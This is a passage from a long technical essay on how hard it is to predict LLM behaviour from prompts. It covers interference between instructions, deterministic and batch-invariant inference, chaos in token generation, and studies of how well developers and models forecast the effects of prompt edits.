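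The rate was even lower in *VCIFBench* (2026), which asked models to follow instructions about videos. Models pointed out that the requirements could not all be met in only 60 of 1,000 replies, and no model noticed the conflict in 65 of the 100 test items. A developer can ask a model to check a prompt for conflicts before using it, but this is less reliable than a compiler's type check. In *ConInstruct* (2025), GPT-4o scored an average of 84.9% at detecting conflicting requirements, while guessing would have scored about 49%.

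### Instructions that are all compatible

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) chose 15 instructions that a program could check, worked out which might conflict, and combined only compatible ones, up to ten at a time. They then tried to predict how often a model would follow every instruction in a prompt.

The first method predicted how often a model would follow all the instructions by multiplying their success rates, measured with each instruction given alone. For ten instructions with a rate of 95% each, this predicts 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The second method multiplied the rates measured when each instruction appeared alongside nine others. Across six models from 2024, the first method's predictions for ten instructions differed from the true rate by 34 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points for the second.

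When a prompt contained many instructions, the failures were close to independent, so multiplying the success rates for each instruction within that prompt predicted well how often the model followed all of them. But the presence of other instructions changed those rates, so rates measured for each instruction alone could not be used in the same way. In a separate test with programming style rules, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only rule and 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 97% to 2%.

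Harada and colleagues could still forecast the average success rate. A formula that used only the number of instructions, fitted to results for up to nine, predicted the rate for ten with an average error of 0.03. A developer could use such a forecast to decide how many instructions to put in a prompt, but not to find out which one the model will fail to follow.

Some instructions also have to take effect in a particular order, as commands in C do. *CDR-Bench* (2026) tested whether models keep to the order when they carry out text-cleaning steps described in English. For example, a document may pass a minimum-length check before the model removes personal details but fail it afterwards.

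With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.4 produced exactly the right text for 30.3% of single editing steps, 22.7% of combinations whose order didn't matter, and 14.0% of combinations whose order did. For these rates, a task counted as solved if the model succeeded with any of three wordings. When the model had to decide whether to keep a document, it was right 62% of the time if the check came first and 15% if the check came after all the edits. Reasoning was off because companies clean text in bulk and want to do it cheaply. Asking GPT-5.4 to write out a plan first raised the success rate on order-dependent edits to 18.2%.

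### A chef in the job-matching rules

Contradictions, length limits and ordering all involve instructions that concern the same piece of text. Lin and Liu looked for interference between instructions that should be unrelated. They used career-ops, an open-source agent that compares job advertisements with a candidate's CV. Its prompt includes a table of job types with keywords for recognising them. They added a "Professional Chef" type and a note about cooking jobs, although none of the 12 test advertisements was for anything like a chef.

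They ran the original prompt and three edited versions three times each on each of the 12 job advertisements, for 144 trials, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding the chef raised the average score for how well the CV matched the job by 0.17 on a scale from 1 to 5 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.31). The score rose for eight of the 12 jobs, but the agent's recommendation did not change for any of them.

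The other two edits had no detectable effect. One added 200 lines about evaluating recipes, and the other changed the layout of unrelated parts of the prompt. Added length alone therefore had little or no effect on the score.

Lin and Liu planned to confirm their findings with a second test, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test corrected for multiple comparisons, but reported no result for it. The effect size they report suggests the finding is fragile. With 12 paired differences, an effect of 0.63 standard deviations gives a t-value of 0.63 × √12 = 2.18, just below the usual significance threshold of 2.20. Correcting for three comparisons would raise that threshold.

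The chef was also less isolated from the score than the recipe text was. Lin and Liu chose the CV score as their main measure because it depends most directly on the table they edited. In a conventional program, a programmer could show that a row nobody matches has no effect on the score, but for the prompt we can only say that the effect is probably small.

### Interference in Claude Code's system prompt

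Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*, studied a longer prompt that many people use, the system prompt of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. He divided a version of it into 56 blocks and could remove 22 of them without breaking the agent's tools or safety rules. For each of these 22, he wrote a test of whether the model followed it, then removed blocks one at a time and in pairs. He also had Gemini translate the prompt into Mandarin, French and Spanish, but kept the test messages in English.

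With the English prompt, removing any block made Claude Haiku 4.5 follow the instructions less well overall. Removing the block on time estimates, for instance, lowered average adherence by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. That block's own test can account for at most 0.045 (1/22) of the drop, so the model must have done worse on other tests too. With the Spanish prompt, removing most blocks improved adherence, and removing the one on time estimates raised it by 0.08.

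Mason suspected that many commands together have a different force in Spanish. He rewrote three of the Spanish blocks as statements, so that an order to use a tool very frequently became "Frequency of use: very high". Before the rewrite, removing pairs of blocks had raised adherence by 0.010 on average. Afterward, it lowered adherence by 0.055. The model also responded differently to three blocks that he had not changed.

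An average rise of 0.010 is too close to zero to show that the Spanish instructions were competing. Mason ran each test only three times, tested pairs on only one model and did not have Spanish speakers check the translation. On several tests, the model also judged its own replies. The explanation about commands is therefore still a hypothesis. The results for single instructions do show how little carries over between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 always passed the test on a rule about saving code changes when the rule was in English and always failed it when the rule was in Mandarin, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did the opposite.

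According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a line added to Claude Code's system prompt on 16 April 2026 made the agent worse at programming in combination with other changes to the prompt. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks without finding a problem. Engineers found the cause by removing lines one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. They removed the line on 20 April.

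Nobody at Anthropic could have found this effect by reading the line, which doesn't mention code quality. Since then, the company has committed to running a broad set of tests on each model for every change to this prompt. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that the company later made this cut for its Fable 5 models because more instructions and examples no longer reliably improved the results. The programmer Simon Willison reports from a conversation with Anthropic staff that lists of prohibitions can also lower the quality of the latest models' work. Cutting a prompt from 50 instructions to 10, for example, reduces the number of pairs of instructions that could interact from 1,225 to 45.

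### Where effects roughly add up

Several studies have tested whether separate effects can simply be added together. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, gave five OpenAI models 164 Python problems with every combination of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. Their interaction is the actual success rate minus the rate without any additions and the three separate effects:

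I = Y − (Y₀ + Δformat + Δpersona + Δurgency)

GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems with the plain prompt. The separate effects of JSON output, an expert persona and moderate urgency totaled +11.6 points, so the model would have solved 85.4% with all three if the effects simply added up. It solved 73.2%, an interaction of −12.2 points. The combination erased the gains from the separate additions and left the model almost exactly where it was with the plain prompt, although Jadhav and colleagues call this degradation.

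For GPT-4o-mini, all eight combinations of three additions scored below the additive prediction, but these shortfalls are not independent because every prediction uses the plain prompt's score. If chance made that score one point too low, every prediction would be two points too high. The newer GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI had trained specifically to follow instructions better, came within two points of the additive prediction on average.

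*Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026) repeated the same instruction in different places and also found that the gains were not additive. The first copy produced most of the effect, and a second raised one measure of compliance only from 73.4% to 74.8%.

Other experiments found smaller interactions or no detectable ones. *PRISM* (2026) asked LLM judges to give more or less weight to two qualities of an answer at once. Across 15 pairs of qualities, the interactions were typically about a third as large as the separate effects. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) combined three sales tactics, such as claiming that stock is low, in the product descriptions that an AI shopper reads. It found no detectable interaction, but it used only six pairs of products, too few to rule out a moderate interaction.

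The strongest evidence that the effects of separate pieces of a prompt simply add up comes from Ming Liu's *More Is Not Always Better* (2026). Liu built an agent on Llama 3.1 8B with five optional blocks of prompt text, for planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, and tested all 32 combinations on questions that require facts from several articles. A statistical model that summed a fixed effect for each block explained 91.6% of the variance in the scores. Including interactions between pairs of blocks raised this to 93.7% but made predictions worse for combinations left out of the fit.

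Most of that 91.6% comes from the tool-use block. Combinations with it scored 0.204 on average and those without it 0.043, and this difference alone accounts for about 86% of the variance. The block also told the agent how to submit its answer, so an agent without it was at a disadvantage. The fixed effects of the other four blocks explain only about two fifths of the remaining variance, and the rest could be interaction or chance.

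Liu also reports that the same block could help in one combination and hurt in another. Adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, but adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. These figures come from one run of 100 questions. The combination that scored 0.254 averaged only 0.170 over ten runs, so much of the reversal may have been luck. On the more capable Claude Haiku 4.5, the blocks had little effect, with tool use alone scoring 0.396 and all five blocks together 0.398.

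Even when the effects of instructions add up, nobody can predict them by reading the prompt. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) tested 8,192 combinations of instructions and worked examples placed before the sum "3+2=". Fixed effects explained 72% of the variance in how strongly Mistral 7B favoured the right answer, and 76% for GPT-OSS-20B. Including interactions between the examples raised these figures to as much as 86% and 80%. But "Pretend you're a math expert" was the most harmful addition for GPT-OSS-20B, while telling either model to do addition by subtracting the numbers helped slightly.

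An additive model thus summarizes tests already run on one LLM and one kind of task. A developer can learn from it that tool use matters far more than planning, and it seems to fit newer LLMs better than older ones. It is least reliable for instructions that compete for the same part of a reply, such as its format, length or last line. The shop's word limit and its request for an explanation compete in this way, so the developer should test them together.

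## Why making a model deterministic does not make it predictable

Engineers can now make a model give the same answer to the same message every time, though it then runs somewhat more slowly. The shop's assistant would no longer quote a delivery charge of 5 on Monday and nothing on Tuesday in reply to the same message. But the developer would still have to run the prompt to find out what the assistant will quote, and run it again after every edit.

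### Randomness from sampling

Before the software picks a token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The software turns the scores into probabilities with the following formula, where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …)

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.25, the most likely token gets 98% and the second gets nearly all the rest, because dividing the scores by a small number widens the gaps between them. At temperature 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

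Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than p. Developers often want the randomness that remains. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that always choosing the most likely token tends to produce repetitive text, and that models do better on mathematics problems when the software samples several solutions and takes the most common answer.

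Random choices can be repeatable. Computers usually calculate their random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed produces the same numbers. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* demonstrates this with a short script that asks Llama 3.1 8B for a one-sentence story about a broken robot. Across two runs, the story written at temperature 0 stayed the same, as did the one written at temperature 0.7 with a fixed seed, but the one written at 0.7 without a fixed seed changed.

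### Rounding and other people's requests

According to the post, neither setting guarantees identical output, and users of commercial models see replies vary at temperature 0. The variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would add 4 to 1,230, get 1,234 and store 1,230. Adding another 4 would leave the total at 1,230. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, then 1,238, which it would store as 1,240.

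Errors like this are normally far too small to affect which token the model chooses, unless two tokens are almost tied. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model continuing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 50.0% and "butter" 49.9%, adding numbers in a slightly different order could put "butter" ahead, and the rest of the recipe would then follow from "butter".

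It is less obvious why the order of addition should differ between two runs. A graphics chip's cores work in parallel and may finish in any order, but the programs that run a language model on the chip hardly ever add numbers in the order in which they arrive, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post Horace He wrote in September 2025. When Horace He repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, every result was identical to the last bit. Many programmers had blamed the parallel cores, and Willison wrote in a note of the same title (2025) that he had too, until the post corrected him.

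The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. In a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum by itself. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each long sum between several cores and then adds their subtotals. A request may therefore get slightly different rounding in a batch of 3 than in a batch of 200. The server would return the same replies if it processed exactly the same batches again, but each user controls only one of the requests and can't see the others, so the variation looks random to that user.

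Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3 235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The lab then replaced the programs that do the additions with versions that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. For example, some standard software divides a sum of 1,000 numbers into enough equal pieces to keep the cores busy. The lab's version fixes the size of the pieces, so 1,000 numbers always make three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these batch-invariant programs, all 1,000 texts were identical.

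### What repeatability costs

Fixing the order of additions slows the model down, because the chips can no longer use some of their shortcuts. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source system for running LLMs on servers, adopted the method within weeks. vLLM, another widely used system, now has a similar mode.

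*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGLang's deterministic mode, tested with Llama 3.1 8B, processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than the normal mode. It also slowed down replies to users who didn't need it. A server handling a batch of 11 requests normally produced 931 tokens per second, but only 415 when one of those requests required a repeatable reply.

LLM-42 avoids most of this cost by checking replies afterwards:

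1. The model generates a few dozen tokens in the fast, variable way.
2. A second pass recalculates the same tokens in a batch of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order.
3. The system keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement and replaces the one that differs with the recalculated token.
4. It discards everything after that and carries on from there.

Users see only checked tokens. The second pass takes little time because it checks many tokens at once, whereas generation produces them one by one. In the test with 11 requests, the server produced 911 tokens per second. More than half of the requests needed no correction, since a change in rounding seldom changes a token. When it does, the change affects the tokens that follow. Gond and colleagues generated replies of 512 tokens with and without other requests in the batch. The two versions of a reply typically matched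 for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common.

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the first precise definition of what a deterministic system should guarantee. If the model, hardware and software settings stay fixed, and two requests have the same prompt and random seed, the model must give every possible next token the same score, down to the last bit, at each position that both replies reach. This must hold whatever else the server is doing, including when it splits a long prompt into parts or reuses earlier calculations.

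Qin and colleagues tested two versions each of vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes, and none met this standard. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four passed every test, but on Gemma 3 4B, all four produced some mismatched scores in every category. A mismatch in the last digit rarely changes the chosen token, so users might never notice, but it means the modes cannot guarantee matching scores. Vosti, a system the researchers built to meet their definition, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes or either system's normal mode.

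Vosti also comes with about 65,000 lines of machine-checked proof, more than Leroy needed for CompCert. Leroy's proof relates the compiled program to the meaning of its source code, whereas the proof by Qin and colleagues relates two runs of a model to each other. They point out that a system that answered every prompt with token number zero would satisfy their definition.

### One input twice and two inputs once

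A deterministic model gives the same reply every time it is run on the same prompt. Predicting the model means working out its reply to a different prompt, which may be an edited version of the first or one that nobody has tried. We can't work out that reply just from knowing that the model is deterministic, even if the two prompts differ by a single letter.

A cryptographic hash function is deterministic but unpredictable. SHA-256, which software uses to check that nobody has altered a file, turns any text into a string of 64 digits and letters. For "hello" the string begins 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" it begins 185f8db3. Anyone who runs the function will get the same two strings, but knowing the first doesn't help them predict the second without doing the whole calculation. The designers intended this, because otherwise a forger could look for a change to the file that left the string the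 same.

By contrast, a compiler that picks registers at random produces different machine code from one build to the next, but you can still work out the program's behaviour from the source.

| System | Same output every time? | Can a reader work out what an edit will do? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary C compiler | Yes | Usually |
| Compiler that picks registers at random | No, but the program behaves the same | Usually |
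| SHA-256 | Yes | No |
| LLM with random sampling | No | Not from the text |
| LLM with deterministic inference | Yes | Not from the text |

An LLM is much easier to predict than a hash function because training leads it to give broadly similar replies to similar prompts, and most rewordings don't change most answers. The hash function shows only that determinism by itself doesn't help anyone predict an output. Anything a developer can predict about an LLM comes from the regularities it learned, which are just as strong when the software samples at random. This is why furyofantares could accept that LLMs are technically deterministic but deny that they are deterministic in practice.

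Choosing the most likely token every time can make the effect of an edit more abrupt. Suppose a customer reports a damaged parcel, and the model's reply has a 51% chance of beginning with "Yes", which leads to a refund, and a 49% chance of beginning with "Unfortunately", which leads to a refusal. The developer then changes a sentence about tone, which happens to reverse the two figures. At temperature 1, the share of customers who get a refund for that message falls from 51% to 49%, but at temperature 0 it falls from 100% to zero. Before the edit, every reply at temperature 0 led to a refund, so the developer could not have seen from the replies how close the two probabilities were.

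With random sampling, customers with identical complaints get different treatment, which the shop may like even less. But the example shows that getting the same output every time is no evidence that the output will stay the same after a change.

Determinism does make each test more informative. If the shop tries its assistant on 500 customer messages, one run of each shows what it will say to those exact messages until something in the system changes. With random sampling, each message needs many runs. Either way, the next customer will probably write something that isn't among the 500. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words, and although only a small fraction of them make sense, that is still far too many for any shop to test.

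### Chaos in deterministic systems

Physics offers many examples of systems that follow exact rules but defeat long-range prediction. In a chaotic system, a small difference between two starting points grows by roughly the same factor at every step. If δ(0) is the difference at the start, the difference after t steps is about

δ(t) ≈ δ(0)e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, sets the speed of growth. Say λ is 0.3 and the starting points differ by one millionth. The difference grows by 35% a step and reaches 1 after about 46 steps. If someone measures the start a thousand times more precisely, so that the uncertainty is one billionth, the forecast lasts only 23 steps longer. The formula applies only while the difference is small, because a chaotic system stays within bounds and the growth has to level off.

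An LLM at temperature 0 also feeds each result into the next step, so several researchers have looked for chaos in it. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny changes to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. In about 90% of the pairs of original and altered runs, both runs at first produced the same tokens, and the difference between their internal vectors stayed small or shrank. Then one token differed, and the texts quickly diverged.

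These jumps don't fit the smooth curve of the formula, and the researchers could not obtain a reliable overall value of λ, so they measured the number of tokens before the first difference instead. They also restricted the model to a window of recent tokens. With a window of medium length, the altered prompt fell outside the window before any token had changed, and the two texts never separated. A small difference therefore has an effect only if it lasts until the model reaches a close choice between tokens.

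Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, tested such changes on a much finer scale, moving the prompt's vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B by steps close to the smallest differences a computer can represent. Most steps left the model's final internal vector unchanged, but occasionally a single step made it jump. The median change per step was exactly zero, while the mean ratio of output change to step size ran from hundreds of thousands into the millions. Those ratios are large mainly because the steps were so small, and the vector never moved far in absolute terms.

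To see whether the jumps could change the chosen token, Islam and colleagues adjusted the vectors for "The capital of France is" until the two leading tokens had almost equal scores, then tried a fine grid of further changes around that point. The leading token differed between neighbouring points on the grid roughly 16% of the time, and on one grid the points with the same leading token formed 861 separate patches. Without this artificial near tie, the jumps were unlikely to change the leading token. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average lead over the runner-up and the smallest lead in each series of steps were the same to four decimal places.

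Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, found clearer chaos in a different kind of loop. Jones's software averages the vectors of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one token. It then feeds the average back to the model as its next input, after a fixed prompt, so the loop involves no random choice at any temperature. The loop either settled into repeating the same few words or behaved chaotically, with a positive λ, depending on the temperature and on a vector that Jones added inside the model.

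Jones then ran the same loops twice in Qwen2.5 0.5B, changing only how the requests were batched. The text changed in 173 of the 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of the 192 repeating ones, although both kinds used the same model and had the same sort of rounding errors. Jones could usually tell from about 20 steps of a recorded run whether a loop would be chaotic in the long term, but describes this as a measurement on the run rather than a prediction from the model's weights.

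The batch experiment used the smallest model in the study, with half a billion parameters, and a loop that keeps only the latest vector. Jones treats ordinary generation, in which the model chooses definite tokens and adds them to the text, as a separate system. Thinking Machines Lab's 80 texts about Feynman are better evidence that batches affect ordinary replies from a large model.

Chaos is also a limited explanation for the effects of editing a prompt. Nobody can type the changes that Jaca and colleagues or Islam and colleagues made, because they fall between the vectors of real tokens. A real edit replaces whole tokens and moves the vectors much further. Islam and colleagues found that with larger changes, the input rather than the rounding determined how the model responded. So when an assistant reacts differently to "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", the difference more likely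 comes from what the model learned about those phrases. Even with real edits, though, a single different token redirects everything after it.

A different text may still give the same answer. Feynman was born in Queens, which is part of New York City, so both continuations were correct. Joshi and colleagues cite studies in which final answers at temperature 0 often varied much less than the wording. But they also cite work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same questions varied by more than ten percentage points between runs at temperature 0.

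### Whether non-determinism matters

Many programmers nevertheless see non-determinism as a large part of the problem. Trail of Bits considers determinism a more important difference between compilers and LLMs than the level of abstraction. Seemann requires a translation between levels of abstraction to be well defined and deterministic, and finds that programming with LLMs is neither. He borrows a distinction from Rich Hickey, the designer of Clojure, who calls compilers tools and LLMs automation. People can predict what a tool will do once they have mastered it, but they have to trust automation to do what they intend, and Seemann finds that hard when it is non-deterministic.

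Deterministic inference would make the translation repeatable but not well defined, and the lack of a definition is probably the more important half of Seemann's complaint. A repeatable translation without a definition resembles the hash function, which nobody can master through practice. Programmers could still rely on the compiler that picks registers at random, because its translation is well defined.

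With deterministic inference, a stored prompt would give the same behaviour each time, as Fowler wanted in *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, provided the team also keeps the model and the system it runs on. But programmers store source code mainly so that they can change it later. Even with deterministic inference, changing one word of the prompt may change an early token when the team regenerates the program. The model may then write a different program from that point on, with new bugs in parts unrelated to the edit.

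*I still care about the code*, an article on Fowler's website, calls LLMs "inferrers" and contrasts them with compilers, whose output is repeatable and predictable. It suggests that forcing a model to give the same output might result in input that is no longer natural language, and might lose what makes LLMs valuable. This was too pessimistic about repeatability, since the batch-invariant programs accept the same English prompts and change the output only through rounding. The warning is more convincing about predictability, because rules that let a reader derive the output would turn the prompt into something like a programming language.

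In *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (2026), the engineer Steven Sklar explains why he dropped his objection to non-deterministic models. He argues that a program has to produce exact results but can be written correctly in countless ways, so the process of writing it need not be repeatable. He compares the model to an actor in a system, with code as its output. Two competent programmers would also write the delivery rule differently, and the shop would accept either version if it charged the right amounts.

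Sklar's argument depends on somebody checking the result, so it applies to generated code but not to an assistant that answers customers directly. He recognises this and recommends that agents call tested programs for operations that must give the same result every time.

Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic inference does harm because testing one fixed reply per prompt hides all the others the model could give. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one reply out of 1,000. A test at temperature 0 will miss this unless the dangerous reply is the most likely one, whereas a thousand random samples have a 63% chance of including it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). They therefore recommend aiming instead for stable proportions of different replies between runs, and for replies that stay safe, meet the constraints and keep roughly the same meaning even when the wording varies.

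This is a strong objection to testing a model at temperature 0 and then deploying it with random sampling. If the deployed model also runs at temperature 0, users never see the rare reply to that prompt, and the danger comes from other prompts whose most likely reply is harmful. Joshi and colleagues point out that an attacker who finds such a prompt can rely on it to work every time.

The objection is weaker against batch-invariant programs, although the paper criticises them by name, because they keep rounding consistent without fixing the temperature. Gond and colleagues describe a sampling method in SGLang that always makes the same random choices for the same input and seed. A tester can draw 1,000 replies, each with a different seed, to see how they vary, and still reproduce any dangerous reply exactly.

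### What a repeatable model is good for

Reproducing a bad reply is often the first step towards explaining it. When a customer complains that a shop's assistant refused a refund, a developer using a deterministic model can rerun the conversation, get the same refusal, and then remove one sentence of the prompt at a time to see which ones matter. If the refusal appears in only one run out of 20, the developer can't tell whether removing a sentence fixed it or the model would have given a different reply anyway. Gond and colleagues list evaluation, safety audits and regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken anything that used to work, as the main tasks that need exact repeatability. They observe that developers use deterministic inference mostly for debugging and verification rather than for serving customers, perhaps because of its cost.

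For an audit, the shop would have to keep the model, hardware and software as well as the prompt, because Vosti's guarantee covers only one combination of them. A different chip or a new version of the compiler may bring the variation back. Customers of a commercial provider usually control none of this. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI lets developers set a seed and reports a code that identifies the system's configuration, but promises only that replies will be mostly consistent.

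Repeatability also helps the companies that train models. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and training adjusts its weights according to how well they score. The software that generates the answers often rounds differently from the software that adjusts the weights, so the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same answer. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, the model's scores collapsed partway through training unless the researchers corrected for this mismatch. When both programs gave identical results to the last bit, training ran smoothly without a correction.

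Deterministic inference helps prompt writers most when they compare replies from before and after an edit, because any difference must come from the edit. In the Feynman experiment, which did not use deterministic inference, two runs of the same prompt would have produced the same text less than 8% of the time, since no version appeared more than 78 times in the 1,000 runs. A developer who edited that prompt and compared one reply from before with one from after would almost certainly have seen a difference, even if the edit had done nothing.

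When a prompt edit changes the output, the cause need not be what the edit says. If a developer adds "Be polite" and the assistant stops offering refunds for damaged parcels, an extra space in the same place might have had the same effect by making the model pick the other of two almost equally likely tokens. To find out, the developer can try several edits that don't change the prompt's meaning on the same message, or the same edit on a few hundred messages, and count how often the assistant stops offering the refund.

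## How well people and models predict the effect of changing a prompt

People can test how well they predict a prompt's effects by writing down what an edit should do, making the edit, running the model and comparing the result with the prediction. A C programmer who changes `>` to `>=` in the shop's delivery rule can predict that only orders of exactly 50 will cost less, and will be right. Someone who edits the shop's system prompt can also make a prediction, but needs a record of past predictions to know how far to trust it. That record should be compared with a baseline of always predicting "no effect", because many edits change nothing noticeable, and a person who always makes that prediction can be right most of the time without understanding the model.

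### What developers say about their own predictions

Liang and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, who had a median of 8.5 years of programming experience and had written a median of ten prompt programs. All of them learned what a model would do with a prompt by running it. They started with a guess, looked at some outputs, formed a belief about the model, edited the prompt based on that belief and ran it again. Eleven said they were not always confident in these beliefs. One, an engineer at a large technology company, had never felt confident about predicting a model's behaviour and added, "I don't think I ever will."

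Some of the developers' beliefs contradicted each other. Nine put worked examples in their prompts to get better results, while three avoided examples because they thought the model would imitate them too closely. Both groups may have been right about their own models and tasks, but if so, developers can't safely assume that either belief holds for other prompts.

When an output was wrong, six of the developers tried changes more or less at random, and eight described changes that had failed to fix the error. Other edits worked, but the developers who made them couldn't explain why. One developer asked for code explanations that a sixth grader could understand, and got long ones. The developer then added to the prompt that "sixth graders don't really like reading", and "for some reason" the explanations became shorter.

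These are recollections about models of the GPT-4 generation, and nobody counted how many of the developers' predictions came true. Liang and colleagues expect prompts to become less fragile as models improve, but expect that developers will still learn how a model behaves by running it.

### Prompts that should have improved forecasts

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared a plain prompt that asked for the probability of an event with 37 variants that each added one technique. Their team included Philip Tetlock, who is known for his research on people who forecast unusually well. Some techniques came from research on LLMs, such as reasoning step by step, and others from research on human judgement, such as starting from how often similar events have happened. Four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and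 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events too recent to be in their training data.

The researchers graded the forecasts with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23, while always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

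In the main analysis, 35 of the 37 techniques made no detectable difference, and the other two made the forecasts worse. Telling the model to use Bayesian reasoning, the textbook method for revising a probability in light of evidence, raised the score (higher is worse) by 0.030. Propose-Evaluate-Select raised it by 0.033. A simpler analysis, which did not adjust for some questions being harder than others, also found small improvements of 0.015 to 0.019 for three techniques, two of which asked the model how often similar events happen. The margin of error in the main analysis was about 0.01 either way, so it could have missed gains of that size.

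The techniques that made no difference on average still changed individual forecasts. With the step-by-step prompt, the average score improved by 0.016, but the standard deviation of the change was 0.128, eight times as large, because many forecasts got considerably better and many considerably worse.

The two failures are hard to explain even after seeing the results. The Bayesian prompt made the models more decisive. Their forecasts were on average 19.9 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the plain prompt. This may explain its failure, because a decisive forecast is penalized more when it is wrong. But the step-by-step prompt and Propose-Evaluate-Select made the models about equally decisive, at 17.2 and 17.5 points, and only Propose-Evaluate-Select made the forecasts worse.

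In a follow-up, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts and added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. They combined the most promising techniques, used OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompt-writing tools, and borrowed prompts from published research. No prompt produced a significant improvement. The only significant effect in the main analysis came from a prompt written by expert human forecasters, which worsened the score by 0.023.

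The study is weak evidence about what prompts can do in general, because forecasting is a demanding test of a prompt. One question was whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature in a week's time, and no wording can supply the missing information. The study is better evidence about expert advice on prompting, since every technique had some research or theory behind it and hardly any of them helped.

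### Guessing the outcome of an edit

Models can also try to predict what an edit will do, but early results were poor. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,469 questions with nine rewordings of each, and tested whether a predictor could tell which wordings would get a correct answer. On trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B predicted success nearly every time and was right less than half the time. A small classifier trained for the task was right about 66% of the time, while always predicting failure would have been right between 52% and 55% of the time.

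Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, gave a similar task to much stronger models. They looked for cases in which a model had done something unexpected, mostly in real conversations between users and chatbots. In one, a user wanted an explanation of a script containing this JavaScript function:

`function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

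The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma 3 27B got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies, giving, for example, 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only one of 30 replies, so the names `max` and `min` had apparently misled the model. A comment explaining what the two parameters did hardly helped, as the model still got the range wrong 73% of the time.

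Consistently renaming a JavaScript function's parameters can't change what the function computes, but the same edit inside a prompt nearly eliminated the error.

The researchers automated the search for such cases:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies, picks out an unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that determines whether a reply shows it.
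3. An agent based on the same model edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and collects 30 new replies for each edit. Another model counts how many show the behaviour.
4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

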